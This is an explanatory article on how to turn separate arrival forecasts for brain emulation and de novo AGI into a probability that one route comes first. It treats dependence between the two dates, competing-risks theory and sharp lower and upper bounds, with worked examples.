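# Which of two dependent routes to advanced AI arrives first: turning separate arrival forecasts into a probability of order

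## Two routes, two arrival dates and the chance that one comes first

Researchers may reach advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by more than one route, and forecasters usually study each route separately. Some estimate when engineers will run a working copy of a human brain on a computer. Others estimate when AI built without such a copy will match people at most intellectual work. Each estimate spreads probability over a range of dates. The two estimates alone are not enough to determine which route is likely to succeed first, because the same chips, money and research tools affect both dates. The ordering probability is the chance that route A succeeds before route B.

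### The routes, and why people ask about their order

Brain emulation means scanning a human brain and running a model of it on a computer so that the model behaves as the brain does. Developers build de novo AI without copying a particular brain; today's large trained models are examples. Brain-inspired AI borrows algorithms or architecture from neuroscience without emulating any particular brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, divides the field in much the same way. He uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the general term for AI at least as smart as humans in most or all respects. Flourish, a startup now taking the brain-inspired route, studies real neurons to build AI that needs far less power. It has raised $500 million, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026).

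*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causal processes, at a chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the diarist's style, but would most likely make up an answer about a childhood memory that the diary omits. By this standard, the Stanford Digital Brain Project is not attempting emulation, although its founders speak of a "digital twin". The team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such imaging cannot pick out single neurons, and the project does not aim to copy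 any one person's brain.

Work closer to real emulation is still at the scale of insects. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of a fruit fly's brain that steers a simulated body towards food and makes it stop to groom. The model has about 140,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. The team chose by hand how strongly the model's signals act on the body, and the model largely lacks the ability to learn.

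People care about the order mostly because of safety. An emulated person might retain human values, and Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports that forecasts of earlier AGI had led some people to wonder whether a concerted effort could speed emulation up enough to matter. Eth would also prefer emulation first, partly because fast-thinking emulated researchers could then help make de novo AI safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is less sure. In *Superintelligence*, as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27*, he points out that a second transition, to de novo AI, might still follow, and that work on emulation might yield brain-inspired AI instead. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops the second concern, arguing that researchers will learn to emulate parts of the brain long before they can emulate a whole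 one, and that AI developers will use those parts. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that emulation is unlikely to arrive before AGI at all. A funder choosing between these positions needs to know roughly how likely emulation is to come first, and how far funding could change that likelihood.

### Reading an arrival forecast

A route's arrival date is the date it first succeeds, so a forecaster has to define success, and a looser definition would give an earlier date. Zanichelli and colleagues, for instance, call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it represents, and they treat its accuracy separately.

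A route's arrival distribution gives the probability that the route has succeeded by each date, and it allows for any chance that the route never succeeds. When there are two routes, the distribution for either one alone is called a marginal, because tables of joint probabilities show the totals for each variable in the margins.

Forecasters often draw an arrival distribution as a cumulative curve, with dates on the horizontal axis and the probability of arrival by each date on the vertical axis. The curve never falls. The median is the date at which the curve reaches 0.5, and the quartiles are the dates at which it reaches 0.25 and 0.75.

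Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) contains a curve of this kind that is useful for practice, though it is old and, as he says, rests largely on his own guesses. He generated 100,000 random scenarios and noted when computing power, scanning and neuroscience had all become good enough for emulation. The curve reaches 0.25 in 2053, 0.5 in 2064 and 0.75 in 2080, so half of the probability falls in the 27 years from 2053 to 2080. The upper quartile is further from the median than the lower one because the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

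These figures cover only the scenarios in which emulation arrives. In 20% of Sandberg's scenarios, computers never became powerful enough. With those scenarios included, the probability that emulation has arrived is 0.40 by 2064 (half of 0.8) and 0.60 by 2080, so it reaches 0.50 somewhere between those years. Anyone comparing this forecast with one for another route has to check that both treat "never" the same way.

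### The ordering probability when the routes are independent

In this invented example, route A's arrival date has a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of 8 years. Route B's is also normal, centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 12 years. About two-thirds of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its centre, which is also its median. A's quartiles are roughly 2030 and 2040, and B's are roughly 2042 and 2058.

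This example pair is unrealistic in two ways. A normal curve has no endpoints, so about 16% of A's probability falls before 2027, in years that are already over or nearly so. The curves also assume that both routes eventually succeed. A real forecast would have to correct both problems, but they don't invalidate the arithmetic.

Suppose the two dates are independent, meaning that knowing when one route arrives gives no information about when the other does. The probability that A comes first is then the chance that A arrives at a given date times the chance that B has not yet arrived, added up over all possible dates. With wide intervals, a reader can do this by hand. The table uses the chance that B has not yet arrived by the middle of each decade, and by 2015 and 2055 for the two open-ended rows.

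| When A arrives | Chance that A arrives then | Chance that B has not yet arrived | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | 0.030 | 0.998 | 0.030 |
| 2020 to 2030 | 0.236 | 0.981 | 0.231 |
| 2030 to 2040 | 0.468 | 0.894 | 0.419 |
| 2040 to 2050 | 0.236 | 0.662 | 0.156 |
| After 2050 | 0.030 | 0.338 | 0.010 |

The products add up to 0.846. Narrower intervals give a more accurate answer, and in the limit the sum becomes an integral. Write f(t) for A's density at date t, which is the steepness of its cumulative curve there, and G(t) for the probability that B has arrived by t. Then

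P(A before B) = ∫ f(t) × [1 − G(t)] dt.

Normal distributions allow a shortcut. A comes first whenever B's date minus A's date is positive, and if the two dates are independent and normal, that difference is also normal. Its mean is 2050 − 2035 = 15 years. Variances, the squares of the standard deviations, add, so its standard deviation is √(64 + 144), or about 14.4 years. The probability that A comes first is the standard normal distribution function at 15/14.4 = 1.04, which is 0.85. B has about a 15% chance of coming first, even though the middle half of A's forecast ends before the middle half of B's begins.

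A 15-year gap between the medians means little unless one knows the spread of each forecast. With the medians kept at 2035 and 2050, halving both standard deviations, to 4 and 6 years, raises the ordering probability to 0.98. Doubling them instead, to 16 and 24 years, lowers it to 0.70.

With lopsided distributions, the route with the earlier median can even be the one less likely to arrive first. Suppose route C arrives in 2030 with probability 0.4 and otherwise in 2045, while route D arrives in 2040 with probability 0.6 and otherwise in 2050. D has the earlier median, 2040 against 2045. But C comes first if it arrives in 2030, or if it arrives in 2045 and D arrives in 2050. If the dates are independent, the probability that C comes first is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.

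### When one date carries news about the other

Two arrival dates are dependent if learning one of them would change the probabilities for the other. A common cause can make them dependent even if neither route affects the other. Computing hardware is an obvious candidate, and Eth lists it among the main requirements for de novo AI, brain-inspired AI and emulation.

In a simpler example, A arrives in 2030 and B in 2035 unless there is a worldwide chip shortage, which has a probability of one half and would delay each of them by ten years. Before anyone knows whether there will be a shortage, A is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2040, and B in 2035 or 2045. If 2030 passes and A has not arrived, the shortage must have happened, so the probability that B will arrive in 2045 rises from one half to one.

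In this world A always comes first, by exactly five years. Someone who had only the two separate forecasts and assumed the dates were independent would put the probability that A comes first at 0.75. They would be allowing a one-in-four chance that A is late while B is on time, a combination that the shared shortage rules out.

The error can also be in the other direction. If there are enough chips for only one route and a coin toss decides which route gets them, A is late exactly when B is on time, so A comes first only half the time. The separate forecasts are still 2030 or 2040 for A and 2035 or 2045 for B, with equal chances. A forecaster could not tell from them whether the ordering probability is 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

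Correlation is the most common measure of dependence. It measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive if late dates for A tend to go with late dates for B, and negative if they tend to go with early ones. The shared shortage gives a correlation of 1, independent delays give 0 and the coin toss gives −1. Independent dates have zero correlation, if the correlation exists, but dates with zero correlation can still be dependent. If A is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2040 or 2050, and B arrives in 2045 when A arrives in 2040 and in 2055 otherwise, the correlation is zero even though A's date determines B's.

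The independence calculation uses the factor 1 − G(t), the chance that B has not arrived by date t, whatever happens to A. The correct factor is the chance that B has not arrived by t given that A arrives at t, and two separate forecasts do not supply that. The figure of 0.85 for the example pair was therefore calculated by assuming that the two arrival dates are independent. Other assumptions about what the routes have in common give other ordering probabilities, even though the two forecast curves, centred on 2035 and 2050, stay the same. A forecaster needs evidence from outside the two forecasts to choose among these assumptions.

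## What a separately given arrival forecast says, and what it leaves out

Before choosing an assumption about dependence, a forecaster has to know what event each forecast describes. One forecast of brain emulation may assume a world without advanced AI, while another may assume that AI arrived years earlier and helped. A forecast may also leave out the possibility of failure, war or a loss of funding. If two forecasts differ in these respects, combining them does not give the probability of a clearly defined event.

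### Undisturbed and actual dates

A route's undisturbed date is when it would succeed if the other route never did. Its actual date is when it does succeed, and the other route's success can bring that date forward, delay it or lead people to abandon the route. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that emulation is decades away if nobody builds AGI, but that it could arrive several years after AGI. It also forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so emulation's actual date could be well before its undisturbed date.

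Forecasters often don't state which date they mean. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimate for *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) has stood at November 2073. The title sets no condition about AGI, so forecasters are presumably estimating the actual date, whether or not AGI comes first, and an emulation that AGI systems helped to build would count.

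A route's actual date can differ from its undisturbed date only if it comes second. If B succeeds first, A's later success cannot have disturbed it, so both kinds of date give the same order. Anything that happens before the first success, such as investors leaving B because they expect A to win, affects both kinds of date equally.

An undisturbed date also differs from a date conditional on the other route's absence. In the chip-shortage example, removing A does not change the supply of chips, so B's undisturbed chance of arriving by 2040 is still one half. But if A has not arrived by the end of 2035, there must be a shortage, and B's chance of arriving by 2040 is zero. Similarly, if there is still no AGI in 2053, something has probably held back other technologies too.

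Forecasters can easily confuse a conditional probability with a joint one. Manifold's play-money market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* stood at 38%, though few people had traded. In a comment there, Daniel Eth first gave about 1%, which was his joint probability that emulation would come first and arrive by 2053. When the market's creator pointed out the condition, Eth divided the 1% by his 40% chance of no AGI by then and got 2.5%.

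### Competing risks and Tsiatis's result

Medical statisticians have a well-developed theory of a similar problem, called competing risks, in which a person faces several possible causes of death and dies of whichever comes first. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, gives each cause a "potential survival time", the age at which the person would die if that cause were the only one. This time, also called a latent time, corresponds to a route's undisturbed date.

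The net survival probability for a cause of death is the chance that its latent time is later than a given age. The crude probability is the chance that a person who faces all the causes at once survives to that age and then dies of that cause. For two routes to advanced AI, net probabilities describe each route's undisturbed date separately, while crude probabilities describe the date of the first success and which route achieves it.

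*A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis* (2022) also defines the cumulative incidence, which is the probability that the first event has happened by a given date and is of a given type. For route A, this is the probability that A has arrived by that date and before B. As the date moves later, the cumulative incidence rises towards the ordering probability. Mohtashami-Borzadaran, Amini and colleagues (2020) use this fact in *Marshall-Olkin exponential shock model covering all range of dependence* to calculate which of two failures comes first.

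Tsiatis proved that even someone who knows the crude probabilities exactly cannot infer from them how the latent times depend on each other. In the chip shortage example, the two dates move together and A always comes first, in 2030 or 2040 with equal chances. An observer who saw many such worlds, but stopped watching each one at the first arrival, would see exactly the same thing if the dates were independent, with no shared shortage and B always arriving in 2045.

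The general proof constructs independent arrival dates that match any set of observations. Among worlds where neither route has yet arrived, A's arrival rate at each date is the rate at which A is arriving first divided by the chance that neither has yet arrived. B's rate is calculated the same way. Two independent routes with these rates would have the same distribution of first-arrival dates as the real routes, and the same chance at each date that the first arrival is A. Tsiatis concludes that a good fit between an independence model and the observed deaths is no evidence that the causes of death are independent.

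It can also give badly wrong net probabilities. In Tsiatis's example, the chance that the first latent time is later than t₁ and the second later than t₂ is

exp(−λt₁ − μt₂ − νt₁t₂).

If λ = 0.1, μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.02, with time in arbitrary units, the true chance of surviving the first cause alone to age 10 is e^(−1), or 0.37. An analyst who saw only the time and cause of each death and assumed independence would calculate this chance as exp(−λt − νt²/2), which at t = 10 is e^(−2), or 0.14.

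Getting around the theorem requires extra information. *The Identifiability of the Competing Risks Model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which data on individual characteristics can identify the latent times. Another approach assumes that the latent times are independent among people with the same measured characteristics. *Ranking of average treatment effects with generalized random forests for time-to-event outcomes* (2021) calls this a very strong assumption, because the measurements would have to include everything that helps predict both events.

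The statistician can count deaths to find how often each cause comes first, but cannot recover the separate latent distributions. A forecaster has the reverse problem. The forecaster starts with the separate distributions, which do not determine which route arrives first, as the shortage and coin-toss examples show. The outcome will not show whether the forecaster assumed the right dependence, because the race happens only once and, by Tsiatis's theorem, even a thousand first arrivals would not be enough to tell.

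### When the first success brings the second date forward

A second route to advanced AI can still arrive after the first, whereas a patient who dies of one cause cannot later die of another. *A Bivariate Extension of the Exponential Distribution* (Freund, 1961) models two-component systems that can keep working after one component fails. The first failure changes the failure rate of the remaining component, much as losing one kidney puts more strain on the other. The same mathematics can describe how the arrival of one route changes the other's chances.

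Suppose, in a new example, that A arrives at a rate of 0.06 a year and B at 0.02. A rate of 0.06 means that, if A has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving in any short interval is 0.06 times the interval's length in years. The chance that A has not arrived after t years is e^(−0.06t), and its average wait is 1/0.06, or 16.7 years. B's average wait is 50 years if nothing changes its rate.

Until one of them arrives, the routes are independent and their combined rate is 0.08. A accounts for 0.06 of that, so it comes first with probability 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. Suppose A's arrival raises B's rate from 0.02 to 0.5, while B's arrival does not change A's rate. The probability that A comes first is still 0.75, because B's rate changes only after A has arrived.

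B's actual date, however, is now much earlier on average. There are two ways for B not to have arrived by time t. Either neither route has arrived, or A arrived at some earlier time s and B has failed to arrive in the t − s years since. Adding the two gives

P(B has not arrived by t) = e^(−0.08t) + ∫₀ᵗ 0.06e^(−0.08s) × e^(−0.5(t−s)) ds

= (8/7)e^(−0.08t) − (1/7)e^(−0.5t).

The area under this curve is B's average wait, which is 14 years, down from 50. The formula in the documentation for Yee's *freund61*, software for fitting Freund's model, also gives (0.5 + 0.06)/(0.5 × 0.08) = 14. B's median wait falls from about 35 years to 10.3, while A's stays at 11.6. B now has the earlier mean and median, but A still has a 75% chance of arriving first.

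This is possible because A usually arrives first, but by only two years on average, while B leads by an average of 16.7 years when it arrives first.

Someone who had only the two actual-date distributions, and treated them as independent, would calculate

P(A before B) = ∫₀^∞ 0.06e^(−0.06t) × [(8/7)e^(−0.08t) − (1/7)e^(−0.5t)] dt

= 0.06 × [(8/7)/0.14 − (1/7)/0.56]

= 0.06 × 7.908 = 0.47.

This makes B the favourite, with a probability of 0.53. Both forecasts are accurate and the arithmetic is correct, but the calculation wrongly assumes that the two arrival dates are independent. If A arrives at t, the chance that B has not arrived by then is e^(−0.02t), because B's rate has not yet risen. Using that figure brings A's probability of arriving first back to 0.75. Most of B's early arrivals happen only because A has already succeeded, but the independence calculation also counts them in cases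 where A arrives late.

If A's success instead led everyone to abandon B, B would arrive only in the 25% of worlds where it came first. The independence calculation would then overstate the probability that A arrives first, putting it at 0.86.

The jump to 0.5 is large, giving B a 92% chance of arriving within five years of A. By comparison, in late 2025 forecasters on a Metaculus question from the user will_aldred (2024) gave a 1% chance that human mind uploading will have happened by five years after AGI. A forecaster who starts from undisturbed dates can work out the order without knowing how much AI might speed up emulation.

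### Routes that may never arrive

Some routes may never arrive. The usual convention is to treat "never" as later than any date, so A comes before B if A arrives and B never does. If neither arrives, neither comes first, so the probability that A comes first and the probability that B comes first can add up to less than one.

Suppose A has an 80% chance of being feasible and B a 50% chance, independently of each other. If feasible, they arrive at the rates used earlier, 0.06 and 0.02 a year, and neither affects the other. Both are feasible with probability 0.4, and A then comes first three times out of four, which contributes 0.3 to A's total and 0.1 to B's. Only A is feasible with probability 0.4, only B with probability 0.1, and neither with probability 0.1. A therefore comes first with probability 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and B with probability 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A 25-year deadline lowers both probabilities,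 because some first arrivals come too late.

| Question | A first | B first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which comes first, with no time limit? | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Which comes first, given that at least one arrives? | 0.78 | 0.22 | – |
| Which comes first, within 25 years? | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Which comes first, given that at least one arrives within 25 years? | 0.82 | 0.18 | – |

People might describe any figure in the "A first" column as the chance that A beats B. The chance that both routes arrive and A arrives first is lower still, at 0.30. Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* corresponds to the last row of the table, because it resolves as ambiguous if neither route succeeds before 2060.

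Combining two curves that each assume eventual success gives the probability that each route comes first if both arrive, which here is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. These figures can be much further from the actual chances of coming first when one route is doubtful. If B had only a 10% chance of being feasible, the two curves would still give it a 0.25 chance of coming first, but its actual chance would be 0.04.

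When a forecaster states the chance of eventual arrival separately, the probabilities for each date need to be multiplied by it, as with Sandberg's curve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median answers put the chance of arrival at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Treating these medians as one person's forecast and multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60% by those dates.

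Other forecasts make "never" harder to interpret. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, asking for the years by which machines able to do most human jobs would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. For the 90% level, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never", and the averages exclude them. In Manifold's *Before what year will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded*, the option "Never" means that uploading is physically impossible, but it also resolves as correct if nobody has done it by 2100. Its 11% price could reflect doubt that uploading is possible at all, or only doubt that it will happen by 2100.

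A route's arrival curve can level off below one even when the route is certainly feasible. In the abandonment example, B's actual-date curve never rises above 0.25, although B would always arrive if left undisturbed. Similarly, *No cure for cure models* warns that a flattening cancer recurrence curve can look like a cure when patients have in fact died of something else first.

### Conditions that forecasts carry with them

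Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), puts the first human brain emulation in the late 2040s, slightly before the experts' median of 2050 for AGI. The two dates are not directly comparable because they depend on different conditions. Schons assumes "optimistic budgets and timelines", with tens of billions of dollars for the human brain, and that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He adds that the human date could be 20 to 50 years out. The experts' date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, but does not depend on a generous budget or success with a smaller system. Removing the conditions would make both dates later, by amounts that neither source gives.

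The conditions attached to a forecast can change when another writer quotes it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes Schons's estimate to support its view that emulation will not come before AGI. It then says this view depends on current levels of investment, which it calls modest. At those levels, emulation would presumably arrive later than Schons's date.

Surveys of AI experts often exclude disasters. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption", and Sandberg and Bostrom, in an earlier survey, told theirs to assume that no global catastrophe halted progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) uses Müller and Bostrom's assumption for its 2023 survey, whose forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming workers at every task by 2047. Two forecasts that exclude the same disasters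 can still give a sensible ordering probability, but only for a world without those disasters. Excluding them also removes some of the dependence between the two arrival dates. In the chip-shortage example, if both forecasts excluded a shortage, they would give 2030 for A and 2035 for B, with no shared delay left to model.

Many forecasts also assume feasibility, as Sandberg's percentiles do. A forecast from a model also depends on the model being right. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one forecaster's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding. His own median was mid-2032, mainly because he thought the model might contain unknown mistakes and because it left out possible data shortages. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. A late tail that large can greatly affect the chance that a slower route arrives first.

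Finally, the two events may overlap. Müller and Bostrom included brain emulation among the research approaches that might lead to their AI milestone, and 29% of respondents selected it. An emulation that could do most human jobs would itself meet their definition, so it could not come before the milestone even if it came before de novo AI. Their dates are therefore not a forecast for de novo AI alone.

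### Questions to ask before combining two forecasts

If the answers to these questions differ between the forecasts, someone has to convert one forecast or ask the forecaster for a new number.

- What counts as success on each route, and could one success count for both?
- Is each date undisturbed or actual? If it is actual, what did the forecaster expect the other route's success to do to it?
- Does the forecast include the chance that the route never succeeds, and does "never" mean impossible or only later than some cutoff?
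- How much funding does each forecast assume, and could both routes have that much at once?
- Which wars, bans, shortages or other disruptions does each forecast exclude?
- Is the number a model's output or the forecaster's overall judgement?
- Does the final answer need a deadline, and how should it treat worlds in which neither route has arrived by then?

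## What two separate forecasts settle without any assumption about dependence

Two arrival forecasts limit the probability that A arrives before B to a range, but don't determine its exact value. In the chip-shortage example, this probability was 0.5 with the coin toss and 1 with the shared shortage. No kind of dependence could bring it below 0.5, because A arrives in 2030 half the time and B never arrives before 2035. Similar reasoning gives a lower and an upper bound for any two forecasts.

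### The floor and the ceiling

Write F_A(t) and F_B(t) for the probabilities that A and B have arrived by date t. B has arrived by then in a fraction F_B(t) of possible worlds. Even if A has also arrived in every one of those, A must have arrived without B in at least F_A(t) − F_B(t) of all worlds, and in those worlds A came first. The argument works at every date, so the best floor comes from the date with the largest gap:

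P(A before B) ≥ max over t of [F_A(t) − F_B(t)].

Swapping the routes gives a floor on the probability that B comes first. Subtracting that from one gives a ceiling for A:

P(A before B) ≤ 1 − max over t of [F_B(t) − F_A(t)].

If B's curve is never above A's, the ceiling is 1.

These limits are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further information. For the floor, let d be the most by which A's curve exceeds B's, and let each possible date for a route have a rank equal to the probability that the route has arrived by then. Suppose the B date of rank u is paired with the A date of rank u + d, for every u up to 1 − d. When B's curve reaches u, A's curve has reached at most u + d, so the A date in each pair is no earlier than the B date. These pairs make up a fraction 1 − d of all worlds, so A comes first in at most a fraction d of all worlds, which is the floor.

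*A Unified Stability Theory for Classical and Monotone Markov Chains* (Kamihigashi and Stachurski, 2024) proves a more general version of the ceiling and shows that some joint distribution always attains it. So if A's curve is at or above B's at every date, the two forecasts are compatible with A never arriving later than B.

### Kolmogorov's question and its answers

Route A comes first when A's date plus the negative of B's date is below zero, so the order of two routes is a special case of a question Andrei Kolmogorov asked about sums. He wanted to know how far the separate distributions of two random quantities restrict the distribution of their sum. Makarov answered him in *Inequalities for a distribution function of a sum of two random variables* (1981), and Ludger Rüschendorf found the same limits independently in 1982.

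Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer (1987), in *Best-possible bounds for the distribution of a sum*, derived the same limits using copulas, the functions that join two marginals into one joint distribution. Each pair of values is a point on a plane, and the pairs that add up to a chosen number form a sloping line. For any point on that line, the quadrant below and to the left lies below the line. The probability of a sum below the chosen number is therefore at least the probability of that quadrant, and the marginals give a lower bound on the quadrant's probability. The highest such bound comes from trying every point on the line. With two routes, each quadrant contains the outcomes in which A has arrived by some date and B has not.

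Frank and colleagues also worked out the limits for normal distributions. If both dates have standard deviation σ and their medians are m years apart, their formula gives a minimum probability of 2Φ(m/2σ) − 1 that the route with the earlier median arrives first, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For this minimum to reach 0.9, the medians must be about 3.3 standard deviations apart.

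Other researchers extended the limits from sums to differences, and medical statisticians now use them to study individual treatment effects. A trial shows how patients fare with a treatment and how others fare without it, but never the same patient both ways. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, found that the usual formula for a difference could give too low a floor when single values have positive probability. Their corrected version, applied to two routes, is

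P(A no later than B) ≥ max over t of [F_A(t) − P(B arrives before t)].

The correction matters for forecasts in whole years. Suppose A arrives in 2040 with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.5, and each otherwise arrives in 2050. Under the old formula, the probability that A arrives no later than B is at least 0.2. Under the corrected one, it is at least 0.7, which must be right because B cannot arrive before 2040. If a tie does not count as a win for A, the lower bound is 0.2. A forecaster who works in whole years therefore has to say how ties are counted.

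### The limits for the example pair

The table gives the gap between the two curves of the example pair, centred on 2035 for A and 2050 for B.

| Date | A has arrived | B has arrived | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 2035 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 2040 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 2043 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 2050 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 2060 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A's curve is furthest above B's about five months into 2043, when the two are equally steep. The gap is then 0.854 − 0.292 = 0.562, so A has at least a 56% chance of coming first, however the routes depend on each other. B's curve is above A's only before 2005, and by less than 0.00002, so the upper bound on A's chance is almost exactly 1. Assuming independence gives 0.85, which is within this range.

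The more confident the two forecasts are, the less dependence can change the probability of order. Halving both standard deviations raises the floor to 0.87, and doubling them lowers it to 0.33. The ceiling stays above 0.99 in both cases.

The probability that A comes first would be near its ceiling if one shared driver determined both dates. A and B would then always arrive at the same percentile of their respective forecasts. If B arrived at its 30th percentile, for example, so would A. A would come first unless both arrived before 2005.

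The lowest probability of A coming first that the two forecasts allow is 56%. If the two dates move in exactly opposite directions, with A at its 30th percentile whenever B is at its 70th, A still comes first 77% of the time. The probability falls to 56% only if the possible worlds split into two groups. In 56% of them, A arrives by about 2036 and B after about 2048, in any combination. In the other 44%, A arrives after 2036 and B before 2048, with B just ahead. If B arrives at the start of 2040, for instance, A follows about nine months later. In more than half of this second group, B arrives less than two years before A.

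Zhang and Richardson describe how to simulate an extreme case of this kind. Adapted to two dates, their method draws A's rank at random between 0 and 1. B's rank is A's minus 0.562 if A's is above 0.562, and one minus A's otherwise. Within the 44% of draws where A's rank is above 0.562, later dates for A go with later dates for B. Compared with the other draws, though, A is late and B is early in this group. A single correlation coefficient would not show this pattern.

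### Two identical forecasts

If both routes have the same arrival distribution, the gap is zero at every date and the limits are 0 and 1. The forecasts then do not constrain the probability of either order, so they do not imply even odds.

*Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and Generalized Stochastic Precedence* (De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino, 2013) uses a construction that shows how this can happen. Suppose both dates are centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of 8 years. Arrange A's possible dates clockwise around a circle, from earliest to latest, so that equal arcs have equal probability. The latest date is then next to the earliest. Choose A's date at random, and find B's by moving clockwise 1% of the way round. B's dates have the same distribution as A's, because turning the circle leaves the probability evenly spread around it.

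With a 1% clockwise move, B arrives after A in 99% of worlds, by about ten weeks if the dates are near 2035. In the other 1%, the move crosses from the latest dates to the earliest, so A is very late and B very early. A therefore comes first with probability 0.99. Moving 1% anticlockwise makes that probability 0.01, and moving 60% clockwise makes it 0.4. An exercise from Harvard's introductory probability course uses the same construction with a random day of the week and the day after it. Each is equally likely to be any of the seven days, but if Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7, the random day has a lower number than the next day six times out of seven.

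Knowing the correlation would not necessarily help. The correlation between the two routes' ranks is 0.94 whether the 1% move is clockwise or anticlockwise, but A is almost certain to arrive first in one case and second in the other.

The probability that A arrives strictly first cannot be exactly 1 here. If A always came strictly before B, its average date would be earlier, but the two averages are equal. Smaller and smaller moves round the circle bring the probability as close to 1 as one likes. The probability can be 0, but only if the routes always arrive at the same moment. The results of Zhang and Richardson imply that some joint distribution always attains the lower bound on the probability that A arrives strictly first, but that for some forecasts the upper bound can only be approached.

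Slightly different forecasts also leave the order largely unsettled. If A's curve is higher than B's at every date, but never by more than five percentage points, the probability that B comes first could still be as high as 95%.

Forecasts of actual dates can have the same problem. In the earlier example where A's success greatly speeds up B, the undisturbed dates limit the probability that A comes first to between 0.38 and 1. The actual dates limit it to between 0.03 and 0.93, because the acceleration brings the two curves close together. Both the correct answer, 0.75, and the mistaken one, 0.47, lie within that range.

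### When the limits are enough

Suppose that by some date A is 95% likely to have arrived and B only 3% likely. Then the probability that A arrives first, and does so by that date, is at least 0.92, whatever the dependence between them. B's chance of arriving first is at most 0.08. The calculation uses only the two probabilities at that date, so the shapes of the forecast curves do not matter.

If a route may never arrive, the formula for the floor stays the same, but A's probability of coming first cannot exceed its probability of ever arriving. In the earlier example, with an 80% chance that A is feasible and a 50% chance that B is, the floor is 0.45 and the ceiling is 0.80, compared with 0.70 assuming independence.

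A forecaster who has only a probability for each decade can still find limits on the probability that route A arrives before route B. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) divides each distribution into slices and treats the joint probabilities as unknowns. For two routes, these form a table with A's decades as rows and B's as columns. The row and column totals must match the two forecasts, and a computer can search all such tables for the lowest and highest probability that A comes first. When both routes arrive in the same decade, the lower limit should count B as first and the upper limit should count A as first.

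These limits assume that both curves are correct. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) widens the limits to allow for errors in the curves. A rough adjustment is to subtract the possible errors in both curves from the floor. If each curve could be wrong by five percentage points at any date, the floor could fall by ten, from 0.92 to 0.82 in the example above and from 0.56 to 0.46 for the example pair.

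Modelling dependence is worthwhile only if the decision could change between the limits, so it makes sense to compute the limits first. Suppose a funder will prepare for B only if it has at least a 10% chance of coming first. With forecasts of 95% for A and 3% for B, B's chance is at most 8%, so the funder can decide not to prepare without modelling dependence. In the example pair, B's chance could be anything from almost 0 to 44%, so the funder needs to know more about what the routes share. If the funder only wants to know which route is more likely to come first, the limits are enough, because A's chance is at least 56%.

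### Are the extremes too implausible to matter?

The example pair reaches its floor only if B arrives a few months before A in many possible worlds, which few people would expect. Someone could reasonably object that limits that depend on such patterns are too wide to be useful.

The objection is weaker in some other fields. *Bounds on the Secrecy Outage Probability for Dependent Fading Channels* (Besser and Jorswieck, 2020) applies the same limits to radio messages that an eavesdropper is trying to intercept. Engineers can measure the signal strength at each position separately, but they have good reason to plan for the worst case because the eavesdropper may choose a position that makes the dependence as harmful as possible. No adversary chooses the dependence between the arrival dates of two AI technologies, so the floor for the example pair is probably too pessimistic about A.

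Still, an extreme case can be plausible. The coin toss over scarce chips describes ordinary rivalry, and it puts A's probability of arriving first exactly at its floor of 0.5. Even the odd pattern in the example pair could arise if the forecasts were of actual dates. A might either succeed unaided by 2036 or have to wait for a technique that B's success provides, and then arrive soon after B. That pattern is harder to explain in undisturbed dates.

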